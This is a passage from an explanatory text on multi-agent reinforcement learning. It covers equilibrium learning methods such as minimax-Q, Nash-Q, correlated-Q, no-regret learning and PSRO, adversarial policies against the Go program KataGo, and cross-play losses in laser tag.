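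The training opponent matters even when the algorithm's target does not depend on it. In his retrospective, Littman accepts the criticism that an uncooperative opponent may keep the learner out of much of the game, so that it plays very badly when a later opponent leads it there. He prefers the guarantee of a later algorithm, R-Max, that it will play near-optimally in all but a limited number of steps. R-Max assigns the maximum possible reward to situations it has rarely visited, which leads it to explore them.

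### Why equilibrium policies from separate runs fit together

Suppose that two training runs each reach an exact equilibrium of the same zero-sum game. Run A produces the pair (x, y) and run B the pair (x′, y′). Agent 1's expected return is u(x, y) and agent 2's is −u(x, y), so agent 1 is trained to maximise u and agent 2 to minimise it.

In each pair, neither agent can gain by switching to its counterpart's policy from the other run. Therefore

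- from run A: u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′)
- from run B: u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y).

Joined together, these form a chain that begins and ends with u(x′, y):

u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y).

All the terms must then be equal. Call their common value v.

The pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Both x and y′ come from equilibria worth v, so agent 1 cannot earn more than v against y′, and agent 2 cannot push agent 1 below v when agent 1 plays x. The pair therefore gives agent 1 exactly v, and neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

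The proof also guarantees that agent 1 earns at least v by playing policy x against any opponent, even one that does not play an equilibrium policy. Single-agent training could not guarantee this. The guarantee holds even if the opponent keeps learning during play, because an opponent facing the fixed policy x is in an ordinary Markov decision process, and no strategy in that process can hold agent 1 below v.

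With shared rewards, the proof fails at its second inequality. In the left-right game, suppose both agents from run A go left and both from run B go right. The proof then needs u(left, left) ≤ u(left, right). But agent 2 is now rewarded for a high u, so the equilibrium of run A implies the opposite, u(left, left) ≥ u(left, right), which is 1 ≥ 0.

A policy with this guarantee can earn less than other policies against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy earns 0 on average against a player that always chooses rock, while always choosing paper earns 1. The agent could therefore adapt during play instead of fixing a cautious policy in advance. Littman concedes that this argument has some merit, but points out that a devious opponent could lead an adaptive agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it.

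### When the equilibrium is only approximate

In practice, training stops short of an exact equilibrium. The usual measure of the remaining gap is exploitability, which is how much more than the game's value an opponent can earn with a best response to the policy.

If agent 1's policy from run A has exploitability ε₁ and agent 2's policy from run B has exploitability ε₂, agent 1's return in the mixed pair lies between v − ε₁ and v + ε₂. Neither agent can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by changing only its own policy. Small errors in the two separate runs therefore cause only a small error when the agents are paired.

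It is hard to tell whether the errors are small, because in a symmetric game every policy breaks even on average against a copy of itself, however bad it is. If two players always choose rock, they draw every round, but either would lose every round to a player who always chose paper. Testing a policy against a challenger gives better evidence, but the challenger may not find the best response, so its success gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

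### Learners that circle the equilibrium

Agents that learn simultaneously do not necessarily approach the equilibrium as training continues. Suppose two players in rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, and each then plays the best response to the other's last move. Both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In the long run, each plays every action a third of the time, which is the equilibrium mixture. But at any moment, each has a policy that the right opponent could beat in every round.

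More gradual learning does not stop the cycle. Suppose each learner changes its probabilities continuously, and the relative growth rate of each action's probability equals that action's payoff minus the learner's average payoff. Let u be learner 1's average payoff.

1. Against any opposing action, rock, paper and scissors earn 1, 0 and −1 in some order. The payoffs of learner 1's three actions therefore sum to zero, and their growth rates sum to −3u.
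2. Learner 2's average payoff is −u, so its growth rates sum to 3u.
3. All six growth rates together sum to zero, which means that the product of the six probabilities never changes.

This product reaches its maximum, (1/3)⁶, only when both learners play the equilibrium. Learners that start anywhere else keep a smaller product, so they can never reach the equilibrium.

The learners' average play does approach the equilibrium. The constant product keeps every probability above a fixed positive level, so the ratio between any two of learner 1's probabilities stays bounded, and the two must have the same long-run growth rate. The difference between their growth rates is the difference between the two actions' payoffs against learner 2. Over the long run, all three actions therefore have the same average payoff against learner 2, which is possible only if learner 2 has played each action equally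 often. The same argument applies to learner 1's play.

A designer who saves only the final policies gets one point on the cycle rather than the average. Some methods therefore keep track of past play. In fictitious play, each learner responds to how often its opponent has taken each action so far. With neural networks, averaging policies requires an additional method, because averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their policies.

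### A level score that hid a collapse

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which continued training made an agent much worse, but this was not visible in its results against its training partner. Two agents move on a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they cross. An agent can also lock a tile to stop its opponent from repainting it. The agent that holds more tiles after 250 steps wins.

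The two agents learned together with proximal policy optimisation. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that acted at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Meanwhile, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%, because the two had changed together.

The final pair cannot be a Nash equilibrium if the goal is winning, although Singh calls it one between two specialised policies. The game is symmetric and fewer than 2% of games end in a tie, so an equilibrium policy would win about half its games or more against any opponent. The pair might still be an equilibrium for the training rewards, which are not exactly opposed because each agent also receives a reward for its own locks.

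Singh's remedy was to replace the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. Across ten runs with this change, the agents won an average of 77.1% of games against a random player, with a range of 55.7% to 93.9%. This improvement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agents had now also trained against the test opponent. The evidence for the collapse is a single run in one game. In a further run that used the remedy but left the agent's inputs unscaled, the agent won nearly every recent game against its training partner, but then won only 12.6% against the random player.

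### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Go is a much larger test. The players take turns and see the whole board, so an optimal policy does not need to randomise. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns by playing against itself and plays far better than the best humans. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage.

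In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their method resembles KataGo's own training, except that an attacker learns only from its own moves and uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looks ahead. Because KataGo is frozen, training an attacker is an ordinary single-agent problem.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained again.

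The second attacker exploits a different weakness: it lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Both attackers play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo, which beats strong humans. The result is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles largely disappear among highly skilled players of games like Go. The cyclic attack also worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

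### Attempts to make Go programs robust

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

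For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

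| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
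| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training the defender.

The nine rounds helped. The final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, and the separately trained attacker, which had used less than 5% of the defender's computation, was nearly harmless once the defender searched more deeply. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at a very high search setting. Humans find the variants of the cyclic attack much alike and about equally easy to stop, but the program learned to stop the ones it had faced in training without learning what they had in common.

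The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program has little reason to explore when its opponent has the same strength and blind spots. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. The Go analysis service AI Sensei says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since gained a significantly stronger transformer network. Greater strength in ordinary games does not establish robustness. The ratings on KataGo's training site come only from games between KataGo networks, although the site uses a variety of them to limit rock-paper-scissors effects.

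Tseng and colleagues see some hope because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so a large enough collection of attacks might cover the weaknesses that matter. In their nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They also propose methods that train against a population of different strategies or aim directly at an equilibrium. One of these, DeepNash, has already scaled to the board game Stratego, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it on Go.

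## Two grid games: learning an equilibrium when interests partly differ

Many tasks fall between the shared rewards of the climbing game and the opposed rewards of soccer. For example, two delivery robots may each be rewarded for finishing their own round, but neither gains from a collision. In such general-sum games, the value of a position depends on which equilibrium the agents will play from there. Hu and Wellman (2003) developed an algorithm for this setting in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* and tested it on two small grid games.

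### The two games

Both games use a 3 × 3 grid. Agent 1 starts in the bottom left corner and agent 2 in the bottom right. They move at the same time, one cell per turn. If they try to enter the same cell, both bounce back and lose 1, unless the cell is a shared goal. An agent that reaches its goal earns 100, and the game ends. If both arrive on the same turn, both earn 100. The discount factor is 0.99.

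In the first game, each agent's goal is the opposite top corner, four moves away. The routes cross, but the agents have many ways to avoid each other, and every equilibrium gives each of them 0.99³ × 100 = 97.0.

In the second game, both agents have the same goal, the top middle cell. The only reliable three-move route starts through the bottom middle cell, which only one agent can enter. An agent that instead moves up from its corner meets a barrier, which it passes half the time. If agent 1 takes the bottom middle cell, it earns 0.99² × 100 = 98.0. Agent 2 arrives on the same turn if it passes the barrier on its first attempt, and too late otherwise, so its expected return is 49.0. The game has three equilibria with different values.

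| First move | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes the middle, agent 2 goes up | 98.0 | 49.0 |
| Agent 1 goes up, agent 2 takes the middle | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| Each heads for the middle with probability 0.97 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

None of these is jointly optimal. If the agent ahead turned back whenever the other fell behind, and both kept trying until they could arrive together, each would earn about 95, for a total of 190 instead of 147. But an agent that is ahead gains about six points by finishing alone, although its partner loses more than ninety.

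### How Nash-Q works

Like minimax-Q, Nash-Q stores a value for every combination of actions. Each agent keeps two tables, Q₁ for agent 1's returns and Q₂ for agent 2's. In each state, the two tables define a one-shot game, called the stage game. An update has four steps.

1. Both agents act in state s. Each observes both actions, both rewards and the next state s′.
2. Each agent computes a Nash equilibrium (π₁, π₂) of the stage game in s′.
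3. It calculates what this equilibrium would pay each agent i: Nashᵢ(s′) = Σ π₁(a₁) π₂(a₂) Qᵢ(s′, a₁, a₂), summed over all pairs of actions.
4. It updates both tables: Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) + α (rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′)).

Ordinary Q-learning has the same last step, except that it uses the value of the best action instead of Nashᵢ(s′). If both agents start with identical tables, see the same events and choose the same equilibrium in step 2, their tables stay identical, so each agent runs its own copy of one central calculation.

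These are the values at the start of the second grid game once the tables have settled on the equilibrium that favours agent 1. Each cell gives agent 1's value, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: middle | 96.0, 47.5 | 98.0, 49.0 |
| Agent 1: up | 49.0, 98.0 | 73.3, 61.1 |

After a collision the agents start again, so agent 1's value for a collision is −1 + 0.99 × 98.0 = 96.0.

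Hu and Wellman found that Nash-Q consistently converged in the first game but sometimes failed to converge in the second. In both games, pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely than pairs of ordinary Q-learners to end up on what they call a joint optimal path. Even when only one agent used Nash-Q, both agents performed better than two Q-learners did. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of computing equilibria, because a Nash-Q learner also sees its partner's actions and rewards, which an ordinary Q-learner ignores.

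Agents can also end up in unequal roles without computing an equilibrium. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid without interfering with each other, and the agents settled on an asymmetric solution.

### When two learners choose different equilibria

Early in training on the second game, the start's estimated value is near zero, so a collision appears to be worth about −1. Each agent would then rather go up than collide, and the stage game has one equilibrium that favours agent 1 and another that favours agent 2. Suppose agent 1 always picks the equilibrium in which it takes the middle. Its estimate of the start's value rises, and once it passes 50.5, the estimated value of a collision exceeds the 49 that agent 1 expects from going up. From then on, the middle has the highest estimated value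 for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does.

Now suppose run A settled on the equilibrium that favours agent 1, and run B on the one that favours agent 2. Suppose also that an agent continues along the edge of the grid once it has passed its barrier. These are the returns of all four pairs.

| | Agent 2 from run A (up) | Agent 2 from run B (middle) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from run A (middle) | 98.0, 49.0 | −100, −100 |
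| Agent 1 from run B (up) | 65.1, 65.1 | 49.0, 98.0 |

Two agents that both try to take the middle collide on every turn and lose 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 each. Two agents that both give way earn 65.1 each, more than either earned by giving way to its own training partner. Their total is still lower than that of either original pair.

Agents can also disagree within a single run if they use different rules to choose an equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the updates may then diverge. When Hu and Wellman introduced the method in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1998), they advised combining it with other learning techniques when a game has several equilibria.

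One remedy is a fixed rule that both agents follow. Adams, Padmanabhan and Shekhar (2020), in *Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep RL with Deep Q-Networks*, give their agents a deterministic rule to apply when a stage game has several equilibria, or has none that their method can use. This works if one designer builds both agents. Two designers would have to agree on the rule in advance, including details such as the order in which it lists the actions.

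Separately trained agents can fail to coordinate even when all equilibria have equal value. In the first grid game, every equilibrium is worth 97 to both agents, so the updates are the same whichever one each agent picks. But if agent 1 learned to start by moving right and agent 2, in separate training, learned to start by moving left, they collide in the bottom middle cell, and with fixed policies they keep colliding there.

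### The convergence conditions

Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges to the values of an equilibrium under the usual requirements on exploration and learning rates, plus a condition on the stage games. Every stage game that arises during learning must have one of the following, and the agents must consistently use it in their updates:

- a global optimum, meaning a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff
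- a saddle point, meaning an equilibrium in which neither agent would lose if the other changed its action.

These conditions make the choice of equilibrium harmless. Every global optimum gives each agent its maximum payoff, so all global optima have equal values. All saddle points also have equal values. The earlier proof for zero-sum equilibria applies to them because it uses only their two defining properties: an agent cannot gain by changing its own action, and it cannot lose if the other agent changes its action.

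Without such a condition, a tiny error can change an equilibrium's value by a large amount. Suppose agent 1 chooses between an action worth 2.00 to it and 10 to agent 2, and an action worth 2.01 to it and 0 to agent 2. If agent 1's estimate for the first action rises by 0.02, agent 2's equilibrium value jumps from 0 to 10. The convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning relies on each update shrinking errors in the next state's values by the factor γ, so it does not hold when such jumps can occur.

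Shoham and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a game will meet the condition throughout learning, and note that a designer can hardly check this beforehand. They also find few natural examples outside zero-sum and common-payoff games. The second grid game does not meet the condition even after learning has finished. The equilibrium worth (98, 49) is not a global optimum, because agent 2 would prefer 98. It is not a saddle point either, because agent 1's payoff drops from 98 to 96 if agent 2 also heads for the middle.

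The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman's learners violated it in both games, yet they always converged in the first and often in the second. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) reports worse results for Nash-Q over 100 runs on a one-state game with three actions per agent. In one equilibrium of this game, both agents choose their third action and earn 1 each. In another, both mix their first two actions equally and earn ½ on average. Nash-Q oscillated without converging in most runs.

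*PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) proves a finite-time guarantee for a variant of Nash-Q. With high probability, both agents earn nearly their equilibrium values, or more, in all but a limited number of steps. The proof requires the same condition on stage games. It also assumes that both agents run the same algorithm and see each other's rewards, which keeps their tables identical.

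### Friend-or-foe and correlated-Q learning

Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning, published in 2001, avoids the choice among equilibria by having the designer classify the partner in advance. Against a foe, the agent updates as in minimax-Q. With a friend, it assumes that the partner will help it to its highest value:

V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂).

Both rules always converge, but the values correspond to an equilibrium only if the game has a suitable global optimum or saddle point. The second grid game has neither. If two agents treat each other as friends, both expect to get the middle and estimate a return of 98, so they collide until they have lost 100. If they treat each other as foes, both go up, which guarantees each at least 49 and earns each 65.1. This is not an equilibrium, because either could earn 98 by switching to the middle.

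Agents using the friend version may not find a global optimum even when one exists. In the three-action game above, agent 1 can get a reward of 1 from several joint actions, most of which give agent 2 nothing, and vice versa. In most runs, the friend version settled on a pair of policies that was not an equilibrium, because its rule gives an agent no way to identify which of its own best outcomes its partner also prefers.

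Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 2002, replaces Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device draws a pair of actions (a₁, a₂) with probability σ(a₁, a₂) and tells each agent only its own part. Neither agent can gain by disobeying. For agent 1 this means that, for every recommended action a₁ and alternative a₁′,

Σ σ(a₁, a₂) [Q₁(a₁, a₂) − Q₁(a₁′, a₂)] ≥ 0, summed over a₂.

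These constraints are linear, so an agent can find a solution efficiently with a linear programme. Stage games usually have many correlated equilibria, so Greenwald and colleagues proposed several rules for choosing one, such as picking the equilibrium with the highest sum of values or the highest value for the worse-off agent. Shoham and colleagues object that the method assumes a coordinating signal that may not exist when the agents act. They also cite simulations in which correlated-Q converged to ordinary Nash equilibria, with no correlation between the agents' choices.

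### When correct values do not determine the policy

All these methods calculate policies from Q-values. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved that even correct Q-values are not always enough to determine the equilibrium policy. They proved this for games with two agents and two states, in which only one agent has a choice in each state. One such game, with γ = 0.75, has these rules.

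| State | Choice | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent 1 chooses) | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (agent 1 chooses) | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 chooses) | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 chooses) | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic policies is stable. If agent 2 always keeps, agent 1 should send, for a return of 9 instead of 4. If agent 1 always sends, agent 2 should send too, for 5.1 instead of 4. But if agent 2 always sends, agent 1 should keep, and if agent 1 always keeps, agent 2 should keep too, which restarts the cycle.

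If policies may depend only on the current state, the only equilibrium has agent 1 sending with probability 2/3 and agent 2 sending with probability 5/12. An agent will randomise only if its options are worth the same, so each agent's two Q-values in its own state are equal (both are 4 for each agent). The Q-tables therefore show that both agents are indifferent, but not how often each should send.

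A second game shows the loss of information. It is the same as the first, except that agent 1 receives 0.25 more for sending and 0.25 more when agent 2 keeps. In equilibrium, agent 2 must now send with probability 1/2, yet every Q-value is the same as before. A procedure that uses only these values therefore cannot find the equilibrium in both games. Correlated-Q cannot help, because only one agent chooses in each state, so there are no simultaneous choices for a shared signal to coordinate.

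Value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates all values from the current ones, never settles in the first game. Starting from zero, it enters a repeating five-step pattern in which the preferred choices keep changing. Zinkevich and colleagues interpret such a pattern as a cyclic equilibrium, a sequence of policies that the agents follow in rotation. They found that value iteration reached cyclic equilibria in nearly all the randomly generated games they tried. To follow a cyclic equilibrium, the agents need to agree on their place in the cycle as well as on the policies.

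### Learners that do not know each other's rewards

Nash-Q assumes that each agent sees its partner's rewards. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent adjusts its behaviour based on its own rewards and everyone's behaviour, but not on the others' rewards. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if it adjusts action probabilities smoothly, continuously and without randomness, using only the agents' current probabilities. This holds even if the rule only has to work in games with a single equilibrium.

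The core of the argument uses three agents with two actions each.

1. At an equilibrium where everyone randomises, the other agents' behaviour leaves agent 1 indifferent between its actions. Move agent 1's probabilities slightly while the others stay put. For some other choice of their rewards, this new position would be the only equilibrium, so the rule must leave agent 1 where it is.
2. Agent 1 does not know the others' rewards, so it must also stay there in the original game. It reacts to the others' deviations but never directly corrects its own.
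3. Near the equilibrium, a 3 × 3 matrix describes how small deviations grow or shrink, and step 2 makes its diagonal zero. All deviations can die out at a steady rate only if the diagonal has a negative sum. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game in which some deviations grow.

Uncoupled learning can succeed when the learning rule only has to work in particular classes of game. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) presents learners that see neither the opponent's actions nor its rewards. Two such learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game, and a single learner converges to a best response if its opponent's policy settles down. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) covers the two extremes of opposed and identical rewards. It also cites a decentralised Q-learning method from 2017 that converges in weakly acyclic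 games, where some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time always leads to an equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell showed another exception in 2006: uncoupled learners that remember two rounds and search at random eventually reach a deterministic equilibrium in every repeated game that has one. This is essentially trial and error over joint actions, so it can take very long in large games.

### The cost of computing an equilibrium

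Even when the rewards are fully known, finding a Nash equilibrium may take too long. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally efficient algorithm. Zehfroosh and Tanner note that this hardness already applies to two-player games. It concerns the worst case as games grow, and small stage games like those on the grid are easy to solve. Two-player zero-sum stage games are easy at any size because linear programming solves them.

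A weaker goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The shared device again draws a joint action, but each agent must decide whether to follow it before hearing its recommendation. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the device picks rock for both, paper for both or scissors for both, each a third of the time. An agent that instead commits in advance to a single action still averages 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told "rock" knows that its opponent will also play rock and would gain by playing paper.

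In a one-shot game, linear programming finds both kinds of correlated equilibrium efficiently. In Markov games, efficiency depends on whether the policy may change over time. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the policy must be stationary, that is, depend only on the current state. This holds for two agents that take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. Only one agent chooses in each state when they take turns, so being able to correlate actions again does not help. The paper also gives an efficient learning algorithm for policies that may depend on the time step as well as the state.

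### What learners can reach

Learners can approach these weaker equilibria without knowing each other's rewards. An agent's regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ), summed over the rounds t,

where aₜ was its own action and bₜ its partner's. This is how much more the best single action would have earned against the same partner actions. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret divided by T approaches zero, whatever the partner does.

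If both agents use no-regret algorithms, the joint frequencies of their actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is because an agent's average regret is what it would gain by ignoring a device that replays the history and always playing one action. To reach correlated equilibria, each agent needs a stronger guarantee, that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse correlated equilibria.

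The convergence applies to the history of play, and deploying the agents afterwards can destroy the correlation between their actions. Suppose two learners in the left-right game went left together in half the rounds and right together in the other half, for an average reward of 1. If a designer saves only how often each agent went left and right, the deployed agents will each choose between the two independently with equal probability, and their average reward will be ½.

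V-learning, by Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Tiancheng Yu (2021), extends no-regret learning to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. Each agent stores only a value for each state and time step. In each state, it runs a no-regret algorithm in which an action's payoff is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The agents do not need to observe each other's actions, and the number of episodes they need grows with the largest number of actions available to any one agent rather than the number of joint actions. In general-sum games, the method learns a coarse correlated equilibrium, or a correlated equilibrium if each agent uses a stronger kind of no-regret algorithm.

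The resulting policy replays the learning history. In each state, the agents randomly draw one of their earlier visits to it, and each chooses an action as its algorithm would have at that visit. In the next state, they draw from visits in episodes before the one just drawn. All agents must draw the same visit, for example by using a common random seed. A common seed alone would not coordinate agents from different runs, because their histories differ. In two-player zero-sum games, the agents do not need shared draws, because each agent's part of the average is an equilibrium policy by itself.

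A shared signal can also help in the second grid game. If one coin toss before the episode decides who takes the middle, each agent expects 73.5, compared with 49.4 when both randomise separately. The toss must remain binding after a collision. If each collision led to a new toss, the agent told to go up would collide on purpose, because it would expect −1 + 0.99 × 73.5 ≈ 71.8 instead of the 49 it gets by going up.

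Recent work also tries to remove the choice among equilibria by changing the objective. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *DICE* that when a game has several equilibria and the choice among them is unstable, losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They add a reward for keeping choices random (entropy), weighted by a temperature that can differ between agents and states. If the temperature is high enough relative to the agents' influence on each other, the modified game has a unique equilibrium, and their learning method converges to it. They developed the method for language-model agents, where they use the temperature condition mainly as a design principle because it can be too conservative at that scale.

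Agents can still fail to coordinate when the equilibrium is unique. In the left-right game, it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose by coin toss, and this remains true at every temperature because the entropy reward favours random choices. If there is only one equilibrium, it must therefore be this one. Agents from separate runs would then have compatible policies but would match only half the time. The method needs some asymmetry in the task or in the agents' starting behaviour to favour one convention over another.

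### Is equilibrium the right goal?

Shoham and colleagues question whether agents should aim to learn an equilibrium. They argue that a Nash equilibrium, unlike a minimax policy, does not specify what an agent should do. If there are several equilibria, the agents need an "oracle" to choose one. Shoham and colleagues ask why agents should use learning to coordinate if such an oracle exists. They also doubt that an equilibrium of each stage game is relevant to agents that play an extended game.

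They propose asking instead which learning strategy works best against a specified class of other agents. Their example is the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams entered trading programs. These programs did not compute equilibria and mostly did not try to model their opponents' beliefs. The programs predicted market prices as if these were outside events. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2007) expanded the argument in a journal article, and Wellman commented in detail on its last draft.

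Peter Stone replied in the same year that the game-theoretic framing is too narrow, since many multi-agent learning problems do not fit it usefully. Peyton Young's reply set out which forms of learning lead to Nash equilibrium and which only to weaker kinds of equilibrium. This shifts the dispute from whether equilibrium is a sensible goal to what a learner must know, remember or try at random to reach it.

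A more limited defence of the algorithms is that they can compute an equilibrium. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) observes that most of them require coordination and heavy computation, and do not describe how self-interested agents would naturally learn. These limitations are acceptable if one designer trains both agents and deploys them together. Equilibrium is also still a useful test, because further learning could lead the agents away from a pair of policies that fails it.

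Experiments give mixed support for pairing an equilibrium learner with another kind of learner. Hu and Wellman's mixed pairs did better than two Q-learners on the grids. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a broader test, which paired several algorithms in every combination on 57 small games where the agents prefer different outcomes. Nash-Q had the highest rate of convergence, because it keeps playing the same equilibrium strategy once it has learned the payoffs. But this did not seem to lead its partner to play an equilibrium strategy, and average payoffs were very similar across the algorithms. A partner that can adapt may still benefit, since it faces a fixed policy.

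## Laser tag: agents from different runs lose much of their reward

Most of the games so far are small enough to analyse by hand. Agents can lose just as much reward from swapping partners in larger worlds, where a neural network represents each policy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) probably gave the first clear measurement of this loss in deep reinforcement learning.

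### The game and the measurement

Two agents play laser tag on a grid with walls. Each sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can turn, step, stand still or fire a beam of light straight ahead. An agent that hits the other twice scores one point, and the other agent jumps to a starting location. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent loses no points when the other hits it, so the game is general-sum.

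Lanctot and colleagues trained the same pair of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired agent 1 from every run with agent 2 from every run, played 100 episodes per pairing, and entered the average combined score in a table. They call this table a joint policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of mixed pairs. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

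(D − O)/D.

On the smallest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 10.41/30.44, or 34.2%. The agents could see almost all of this map, and they had all trained in the same way.

| Task | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
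| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(For the middle map, the two scores in the table imply a loss of 60.7%, slightly below the 62.5% that Lanctot and colleagues report.)

The loss was greater on larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller share of the map. An agent that cannot see its partner has to guess where the partner is, and it learned to do this from the habits of a single partner.

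In the gathering task, the agents collect apples that grow back at a fixed rate, and they cannot tag each other. In the pathfinding task, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations. Changing partners hardly affects the pathfinding reward, even though it is fully shared. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these tasks require no coordination. Each agent's best route to its destination is much the same whoever the partner is, so a best response to one partner is close to a best response to another.

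Bad policies can also have a low loss. Suppose the combined score is a sum f(π₁) + g(π₂), where each term depends on only one agent's policy. Every agent appears equally often in the mixed pairs and the original pairs, so the two average scores are equal and the loss is zero, even if all the agents play badly.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues address this problem by training each agent against a mixture of partner policies. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats whole policies as the actions of a matrix game. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response. With two agents, PSRO works as follows.

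1. Give each agent a set that contains a single policy, which acts at random.
2. Play every combination of policies from the two sets, and record the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each agent, meaning a probability for each policy in its set.
4. Train a new policy for each agent by reinforcement learning. In each episode, draw the partner's policy from the partner's mixture and keep it fixed.
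5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

Because the partners in step 4 are fixed, the learner faces a single-agent problem. It is not told which partner it has drawn, so it can earn more reward by learning to recognise partners by their behaviour and adjust to them.

Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use.

| Method | Partner policies that the new policy trains against |
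|---|---|
| Independent learning | Only the partner's current policy, which is still learning |
| Iterated best response | Only the partner's most recent finished policy |
| Fictitious play | All the partner's finished policies, with equal probability |
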